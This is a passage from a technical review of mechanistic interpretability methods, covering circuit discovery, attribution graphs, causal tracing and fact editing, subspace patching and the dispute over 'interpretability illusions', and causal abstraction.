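These results weaken the argument that any circuit made of neurons must be very large, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group contains one for words ending in "un". A neuron with several roles can belong to a small circuit if only one role matters for the inputs being studied, but its label may then be wrong in another circuit. Neurons also have an advantage over learned features because they are already part of the network, so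 using them avoids the error caused by substituting a dictionary's reconstruction.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) seems to contradict this, but its "neurons" appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so its comparison probably repeats the earlier mistake and is not evidence against MLP neurons. The paper compared SAE features with these "neurons" on 1,500 ImageNet images and averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. SAE features scored 94% and "neurons" 61% on a standard vision transformer, and 82% and 32% on CLIP.

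### A circuit that no example uses

Averaging importance scores over examples can produce a circuit that does not describe any of them. Suppose a network has four heads. In example 1, head A finds the answer and adds 4 to the answer's score, head B reads A's result and adds another 6, and heads C and D do nothing. Removing A lowers the answer's score by 10, because B then has nothing to read, and removing B lowers it by 6. In example 2, C and D do this work while A and B do nothing.

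| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal, example 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal, example 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

If we keep the two heads with the highest averages, the circuit is A and C, which neither example uses together. This circuit produces only 4 of the 10 points in each example, whereas A and B alone would produce all 10 in the first. If we keep all four heads, the circuit is perfectly faithful on both examples, but two of the heads do nothing in each. A diagram that connects every chosen head to later ones would also show a path from A to D, which carries nothing in either example.

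In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits differ between examples of the same task. For each example, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest scores as its circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the nodes in at least half of these circuits. In the example above, this rule selects all four heads, but any threshold above half would select none.

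They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. *Reuse* is the average share of a single-example circuit that the task's circuit covers. The *specificity gap* compares the damage from disabling a task's own circuit with the damage from disabling another task's. A gap of 0 means that both do equal damage. The table gives median reuse and the mean gap for EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and for RelP.

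| Nodes | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are therefore similar across examples but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits differ across examples but are specific to a task. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced the disabled activations with averages instead of zeros.

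In the Gemma models, the size of the units almost guarantees the result in the first row. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 heads, so a 10% circuit has about 24 nodes, and nearly all the nodes EAP-IG selected were MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 layers out of 26 share at least 22, and disabling 24 MLP layers would ruin performance on almost any task. The Llama and Qwen models are more informative because their circuits contained more heads than MLP layers, yet the EAP-IG gap was still close to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker.

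Addition was an exception. Disabling the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For most tasks, a component's presence in the circuit is weak evidence that it does anything specific to that task. Merullo and colleagues had found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Since the circuits for unrelated tasks also share components, the overlap could instead come from components that every task needs.

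The scoring method also had a large effect. For heads and MLP layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit) of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Neurons and latents across examples

Li and Subramani found low reuse of neurons, while the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found predicted verb forms on new sentences. The results may differ because Arora and colleagues used sentences that followed fixed templates and kept positions separate, whereas Li and Subramani added scores over positions. A 10% circuit also contains over 22,000 neurons, many of which probably contribute little and vary by chance. This chance variation can't fully explain the low reuse, because neurons were reused much less than components at every circuit size, down to 1%.

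The few neurons that did recur were often important. Disabling them reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. But disabling the shared neurons for sentence completion with names left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani tested whether SAE latents combine the stability of components with the specificity of neurons, using Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents per layer. Mean reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were similar, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy. Latents gave smaller circuits than neurons, with 226 nodes on average instead of 2,242, but not more consistent ones. Larger dictionaries did not raise reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

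In the name task, the combined circuit clearly omits what the model needs to choose between the names. The examples shared 256 latents, but disabling all of these left accuracy at 100%. Disabling each example's own top 10% of latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, so the probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because an example's own top 10% contains at least 1,000 latents, compared with 256 in the shared set. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template and that different latents select the name in each example.

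### Pooling over positions

Most automatic methods also add up a component's scores over all the positions in a text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, so an edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals only 5. The sum can also favour an edge with a small effect at many positions. An edge that scores 10 at each of 15 positions totals 150, more than an edge that scores 100 at the one position where it matters.

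They measured both effects on the name task in GPT-2 small. Taking absolute values before adding over positions, which prevents cancellation, replaced 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the subset of examples changed. Switching from the sum of absolute scores to the largest absolute score replaced 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the examples changed. The sum and the maximum therefore select different edges, but this doesn't establish which rule is right, since many small effects can add up to something important.

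A circuit that distinguishes positions needs edges between them, which ordinary EAP does not score. Their method, *position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP), uses the three vectors that connect position t to an earlier position t′ in an attention head: the query at t, and the key and value at t′. PEAP replaces one of these with its corrupted version, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient. Because it includes keys, it can detect a position that matters only through the attention weights, as one digit did in Huang and colleagues' adding network.

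One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The positional circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the pooled ones and were just as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, since a pooled circuit that includes an edge must include it at every position. But the smaller circuit also shows more precisely at which positions the computation happens. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) had already produced circuits of heads at specific positions by calculating the heads' contributions directly instead of patching.

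Averaging over examples becomes harder when the texts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a verb in one and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each text into spans whose roles are shared across examples, so "War" and "Black Plague" would both count as the subject. They add the edge scores within each span and then average over examples. A language model can write this division, or *schema*, and apply it to the data. When the researchers also told it which tokens had large gradients, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people.

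A schema is another choice of unit. For the year task, the language model put all four digits of the first year into one span when it had no gradient information. With that information, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as people did. Small circuits were less faithful with the single span, as expected, because only the last two digits determine which answers are right. Scores can still cancel within a span or between examples, and every text must contain the same spans in the same order.

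### Attribution graphs and error nodes

Explaining one prompt at a time avoids averaging over examples. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with *attribution graphs*, whose nodes are mainly learned features at particular positions. The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, which reads the residual stream x^ℓ in each layer ℓ and predicts the outputs y^ℓ of the MLPs:

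a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′.

A feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

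That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. It keeps the original attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, and it adds back the difference between each MLP's real and predicted output. On that prompt, it reproduces the original's output exactly. It is also linear between features, apart from their activation thresholds, so the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

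A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input.

The differences that the researchers add back appear in the graph as *error nodes*. An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so tracing the answer back through the graph stops there. In one example graph, features and tokens supplied 80% of the inputs to nodes, weighted by importance, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt.

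The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may compute that output differently. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activation in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed more in later layers. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, which is how the researchers use them.

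Some differences come from the units themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven successive features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model also contains that chain, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model works.

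To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues make all edge weights positive, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and sum the products of the weights along every path. As in attention rollout, opposing effects therefore cannot cancel.

The graphs also don't show why the model attends where it does. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends. A word's absence from the graph is therefore not good evidence that it had no effect on the output.

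Ameisen and colleagues report that their features gave better graphs than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, and did not run the same gradient-based tracing on all neurons. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making attribution graphs of several open models, which makes such comparisons easier.

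### Merging features into supernodes by hand

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues first remove nodes with little influence. In an acronym example, the default setting left 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score is their measure of how much of the nodes' inputs the graph accounts for. It was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

They then merge similar features into *supernodes* by hand. In the "DAG" prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this acronym, it only matters that the word begins with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so merging them loses nothing this explanation needs. The same grouping might be wrong for a prompt where the features have different effects.

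None of the automatic clustering methods the researchers tried could produce all the groups of features they needed, and they did not measure the quality of their groups. The group, or supernode, for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. The simplified diagrams also leave out parts that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". A researcher who expects a certain mechanism could therefore choose groups that make the diagram appear to show it.

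Interventions partly protect against this. For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers reversed the activations of the features for a first number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if both numbers ended in 9. This is good evidence that a separate part of the computation handles the last digit. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect if the model treated both numbers as ending in 6, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against interpreting the exact numbers. The test confirms that a group of features has roughly the expected effect, but it doesn't show that another grouping would do worse.

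### Concepts in image models

Circuit methods for image classifiers have often looked for one circuit per class or set of images. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi look for several in a single image. They start from channels whose activation is in the top 1% compared with other images and follow their connections forward through the network. In a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

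An edge connects two channels only if setting the earlier one to zero clearly reduces the activation of the later one and if the images that most activate the two channels overlap more than average. Disabling all the channels in an image's circuits reduced the score for its class by 8.6 on average over four networks. Disabling the same number of random channels reduced it by 2.4, and disabling channels outside the circuits reduced it by 1.7. The circuits therefore contain much of what the networks use.

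The second test makes the circuits easier to interpret but can remove real computation. A channel for wheels and a channel for cars may respond most strongly to different images even if the network uses the first to compute the second. Kwon and colleagues call such connections spurious when the channels seem unrelated in meaning. But the first test has already shown that one channel affects the other, so the connections are spurious only as links within one concept.

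The residual replacement model for vision transformers allows such combinations. In one circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels feed into a feature for "freight car". To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature's activation over all patches, so its diagrams do not show where in the image the evidence is. A circuit for a green apple includes features for "green" and "round", but the averages would be about the same if the green were in one corner and the round object in another.

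The loss of location did not matter for one practical use. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the model had learned to rely on it. For each of seven classes with this kind of problem, the researchers found the misleading feature in the circuit for a single image and disabled it. The model's score for distinguishing images of the class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), and its overall accuracy hardly changed. In these cases, part of a circuit from one example generalised to the rest of its class.

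## Patching windows of layers and subspaces

Activation patching is better evidence than a gradient or an attention weight because it intervenes on the network, but the researcher still has to choose how much to replace. Some experiments restore ten layers together and report the effect at one of them. Others replace a vector along a single direction, which can change the output more than replacing the whole vector does.

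### Windows of layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs each prompt three times:

1. The clean run processes the prompt normally.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer.
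3. The restored run keeps the noise but sets one internal value back to what it was in the clean run.

The effect of that value is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token raised the corrupted run's average by 8.7 points.

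The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which layers recalled the fact. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP or attention layer instead, the effects were generally negligible. They therefore restored ten layers at a time, from four before layer l to five after it, and plotted the result at l. The effect at the subject's last token then peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also restores ten layers at a time in GPT-J, which has only 28.

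Plotting a window's effect at one layer has the same weakness as enlarging a coarse heatmap. Suppose the model recovers the answer only if the MLPs in layers 14, 15 and 16 all have their clean values, and no other layer matters. Restoring any one of these layers alone does not recover the answer. A window of three layers recovers it only when centred on layer 15. A window of ten, placed as above, recovers it for every l from 11 to 18, so the plot shows a broad peak that includes five layers that play no part in recovering the answer.

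Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the effect of patching a window of MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. In the middle of the network, the window's peak effect was 1.40 times the sum's for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Across other measures of success and kinds of corruption, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

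Measuring effects as probabilities can produce such a gap even if the layers work independently. Suppose the answer has a score of −4 in the corrupted run, each of five layers adds 1 to it, and the answer's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.03, so the five single effects add up to 0.15, but restoring all five together raises it by 0.71. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap with the logit difference too, which is the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They suggest that a window may also keep corrupted information from flowing through the patched layers, or that several layers may do something together that none can do alone.

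The noise also affected the result. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the peak was only a fifth to a half as high. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it never encountered in training. They recommend replacing the subject where possible, patching single layers first, and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small. Any effect found by patching a window should then be attributed to the window as a whole.

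### Tracing facts and editing them

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that location should be a good place to edit the fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes the output matrix W of one MLP. It finds a vector k that represents the subject and a vector v that makes the model give a new answer, then adds a rank-one matrix to W so that the edited matrix maps k to v. They chose a middle layer because of the tracing results, although they conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

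In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing effects predict editing success, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they edited one layer at a time and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer, measured with windows of five layers. They defined success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

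Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But edits also worked in layers where tracing had found almost nothing. Many of the 652 facts appeared to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editors normally use.

Tracing tests whether restoring a value brings back the original answer after the input is damaged, while editing tests whether a change can override that answer on an intact input. Hase and colleagues made the two more alike by training edits to bring back the correct answer on noisy inputs. Tracing then predicted editing success to some extent, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

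### Patching along one direction

The residual stream and many MLP activations mix several features, so researchers often patch only a subspace. Let a be the activation vector in the run they want to change, a′ the vector from the other run, and v a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v.

This replaces the part of a along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

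*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Its example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden units h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2·h2 + h3, so only h3 carries the signal. The unit h1 is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The unit h2 is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

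Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

| Part replaced | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies halfway between h1 and h2. The two runs differ by 4 in h1, and the patch adds half of that difference, 2, to both h1 and h2. The 2 added to h2 raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Someone who saw only this change in output could conclude that the network stores x along this direction, although h3, which carries x, is still 1.

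Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the first section's name-completion task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The researchers looked for this signal with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as if a property of the input had changed. They applied DAS to the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after that layer.

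The middle column of the next table gives the reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

| Part replaced at the last position | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
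| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part exists because the MLP has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space therefore cannot affect the output. The learned MLP direction relied on them, as the toy direction relied on h1. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name.

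Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They still found one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on what the MLP had learned.

They also used this mechanism to explain the results of Hase and colleagues. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits had nearly the same effect as changing the activations along one direction. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction, the success scores for the activation change all fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. This is fine if the goal is only to change the answer, but the edit's success doesn't show where the old answer was stored.

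### The dispute over "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. Their main objection is to the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. They applied it to h3, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network. Changes along (0, −1, 2) leave the output 2·h2 + h3 unchanged, and h3 is not at right angles to that direction, so it has a disconnected part too. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct explanation would also be an illusion.

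The result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues add that rescaling this vector to length 1 would make the problem worse, but the patch then gives exactly 5. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6, which is better than h3. With rescaling, every direction with a connected part gives 5, including (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the toy network's output is a single number, which leaves only one connected direction. The rescaled test therefore cannot separate good explanations from bad ones in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has up to 768 connected dimensions.

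Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that natural inputs make activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later layers ignore. They also point out that the toy network has more than one valid description. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the hidden units become (0.71x, −0.71x, x) and the output weights become (1.41, 1.41, 1), so the output is x − x + x. The supposedly illusory direction is now the first unit, which carries a copy of x that the second unit cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. For GPT-2, they reply that the same rotation would mix MLP activations with the residual stream, although heads and MLPs seem to serve different functions. They also doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly.

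Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They consider changing 4.2% of the answers a failure to find anything, and they got about the same figure when they repeated the experiment. The logit difference can exaggerate small changes. For example, if only two names are possible and the probability of the right one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% fall in the logit difference large for one component, because several components contribute to the signal and three effects of this size would reverse the answer.

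Counting changed answers can hide real contributions in the same way. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head of layer 8 separately and found that none changed any answers. Two heads together changed fewer than 20% of answers, and all the heads together changed many more. The signal may be distributed over the heads, or each head's part may be too small to change an answer alone.

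Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it could have learned only to produce one particular answer. The name experiment does not have this problem because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether an explanation of the network should include a part whose effect normally cancels or doesn't occur. An explanation of how GPT-2 ordinarily completes these sentences doesn't need that part, since replacing the whole MLP activation doesn't push the model towards the wrong name, but a description of everything the MLP's activations could make the model do would have to include it.

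### Effects larger than that of the whole vector

Learned directions often have a larger effect than the whole vector that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether this excess comes from the network or from how the directions were trained. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' vectors, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the vector. If we treat the later layers as linear, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

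e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the space into directions at right angles to one another, their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can exceed the whole only if the other parts have a negative total. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖·‖Δ‖),

which is larger than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. The best direction lies halfway between the two, where it both picks up some of the difference between the inputs and moves the output.

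If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole vector changes the output by 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the only direction in which the inputs differ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.21, because it also moves the vector along the second coordinate, where the inputs do not differ. Patching at right angles to that direction changes the output by −0.21. If w = (0, 1) instead, patching the whole vector has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction changes the output by 0.5. That direction combines a disconnected part and a dormant part, as Makelov and colleagues described.

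By the same formula, the most misleading direction adds 8.3 to the output, raising it from 1 to 9.3. Their toy direction adds 4, as much as replacing all three units.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz first measured this at the last vector before the output scores, where patching the whole vector has the same effect as changing the entire input. They tested up to 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded the effect of the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and each model's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error with the whole vector's effect as its target, the median result was within 3% of that target.

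Some tasks paired a singular noun with the plural of a different noun, so the inputs differed in more than number. The excess was about the same when Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the noun and changed only its number. This is evidence against the explanation that a second feature differed between the inputs, worked against the first, and produced the excess by lowering the effect of the whole vector.

They also patched single positions in different layers of the six smallest models. Patching along the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", they patched the vector at "cherished" in layer 10 of a small Qwen model. Replacing the whole vector had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while replacing only its component along the learned direction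 had 86%. When they kept all later attention weights at their original values, the effect of the DAS patch fell from 86% to 9%, so it had worked mainly by making a later position attend more to "cherished".

This pattern is common. Freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's total excess across the 18,221 places, but only 10% of the total effect of patching whole vectors. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-vector patching had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was patched too. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. When training used a squared error to match the whole vector's effect at each place, the learned effect again ended up close to it.

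These results change how some published rankings should be read. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and found that the entire lead came from DAS producing larger effects than whole-vector patching at the same places. The higher score is therefore not evidence that DAS found a better location.

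The size of an effect cannot settle the dispute over illusions. In the toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole vector, so comparing effects would not show that it is misleading. In GPT-2, the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole vector, at 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect larger than the whole vector's is an illusion or evidence of hidden structure. Their comparison shows how much of the effect the network produces when it receives the whole vector from the other input.

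### Errors in attribution patching

*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of patching a component as the gradient times the difference Δ, as the circuit methods in the previous section do for edges. This is a linear approximation from the unpatched run, so it can be wrong if the output changes nonlinearly between the unpatched and patched values.

Suppose the output is t³, where t goes from 0 in the first run to 1 in the second. The true change is 1. The slope is 0 at the start and 3 at the end, so attribution patching gives 0 if we patch from the second run into the first, and 3 if we patch the other way round. The average of the two estimates is 1.5, which is too high by 0.5. The slope at t = 0.5 gives 0.75, which is too low by 0.25.

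Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this ratio of errors holds approximately whenever the data contain every pair in both directions and the patched part determines the whole output. The error at the halfway point is then about −½ times the average error at the ends. When they checked this at the last vector before the output in thirteen models, the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio was −0.52. A researcher can therefore calculate both estimates and use the gap between them to judge the error. Adding one third of the average estimate at the ends to two thirds of the halfway estimate also gives a much more accurate estimate, which is exactly 1 in the example.

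Linear estimates do well at that last vector because almost nothing non-linear follows it. The halfway estimate had a median error there of between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model. Deeper inside the network, attention is a particular problem. If a head gives a position a weight of 0.01 and a patch raises that position's score by 6, the gradient predicts a new weight of about 0.07, but the actual weight is 0.80. Attribution patching would therefore miss almost all of the effect of a component that works by redirecting attention in this way.

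### Compensation after ablation

The dormant direction in GPT-2's MLP made an unimportant part look important, but dormant components can also hide a part's importance. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found components in language models that become active when researchers disable an earlier one. This *self-repair* can partly restore the output, which hides some of the effect of disabling the earlier component.

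Suppose head A adds 4 to the right answer's score and its backup B adds 1, for a total of 5. If we disable A, B increases its contribution to 4, so the score falls by only 1. If we disable both, it falls by 5. To measure what A contributed in the normal run, we can disable A while holding B's contribution at 1. The score then falls by 4.

Both results for A are correct, but they measure different effects. The score falls by 1 when A is missing and the network can adjust, which is the number that matters for removing A from a deployed model. It falls by 4 when nothing else changes, which measures A's role in the normal computation. Spurious localization occurs when a researcher mistakes the first number for the second and concludes that A did little. The name task's backup heads are one reason the single effects in the first section added up to less than the joint effect.

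### Where information passes and where it originates

A patch on the residual stream transfers everything that earlier layers have written to it, so it can have a large effect even in a layer that only passes the information on. For example, restoring the last vector before the output restores the answer completely, although that vector only collects what the rest of the network has computed.

Meng and colleagues tried to separate the two roles by restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in one layer while keeping later MLPs at that token fixed at their corrupted outputs. The lowest layers lost their effect, so they depend on later MLPs to turn information about the subject into an answer. Higher layers kept most of their effect because their residual stream already contained the necessary information. This supports the claim that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts,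 and it doesn't depend on the convention of plotting each ten-layer window at its centre. But it still attributes recall to a range of layers rather than a single layer.

*Weight patching* transfers a component's weights instead of its activations. Suppose training has taught one copy of a model a behaviour that another copy lacks. In the trained copy, layer 3 produces a new signal, and layer 5 passes it on with unchanged weights. Patching activations from the trained copy into the other can transfer the behaviour at either layer, but copying weights transfers it only at layer 3, where the behaviour originates. The experiment is harder to interpret if training also changed layer 5 to use the new signal. Copying either layer alone might then do nothing, while copying both would transfer the whole behaviour, as with the product of two inputs.

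Inserting newly calculated weights, as ROME does, gives weaker evidence than copying learned ones, because the inserted weights can produce an answer through a pathway the original model never used.

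## When a coarser explanation is correct

Moving to a larger unit is often harmless. A programmer can describe a computer's work in assembly code, leave out the individual bits in memory, and still be exactly right. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when this works, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply it to neural networks. The theory compares a low-level model, here the network with all its internal values, with a high-level model that has fewer variables. A map τ turns low-level states into high-level ones. The high-level model is valid if two procedures always lead to the same high-level state:

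1. Set some of the network's internal values, run the network, and translate the result with τ.
2. Translate the setting itself, make that change in the high-level model, and run the high-level model.

In symbols, τ(L_i) = H_ω(i). Here L_i is the state the network reaches after intervention i, ω(i) is the matching high-level intervention, and H_ω(i) is the state the high-level model reaches after ω(i).

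Suppose a network computes y = 2a + 2b, and an explanation replaces a and b with their sum S, so that y = 2S. Now suppose another network computes y = a·b, and someone tries to explain it with the same S.

| Setting of (a, b) | S | y = 2a + 2b | y = a·b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 0 |

In the first network, every pair with the same sum S gives the same output, so grouping a and b is exact. In the second, we can still calculate S from a and b, but the network does not use it as a variable, and knowing that S is 4 does not determine the output.

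For a coarser explanation to be correct, later steps must treat all the values it groups together alike. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this condition with calories, Z = 4C + 9F + 4P, where C, F and P are the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both give 20 calories. If food affects body weight only through calories, a nutritionist can replace the three amounts with Z. If protein also makes people eat less at their next meal, Z alone is not enough.

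### What a valid grouping depends on

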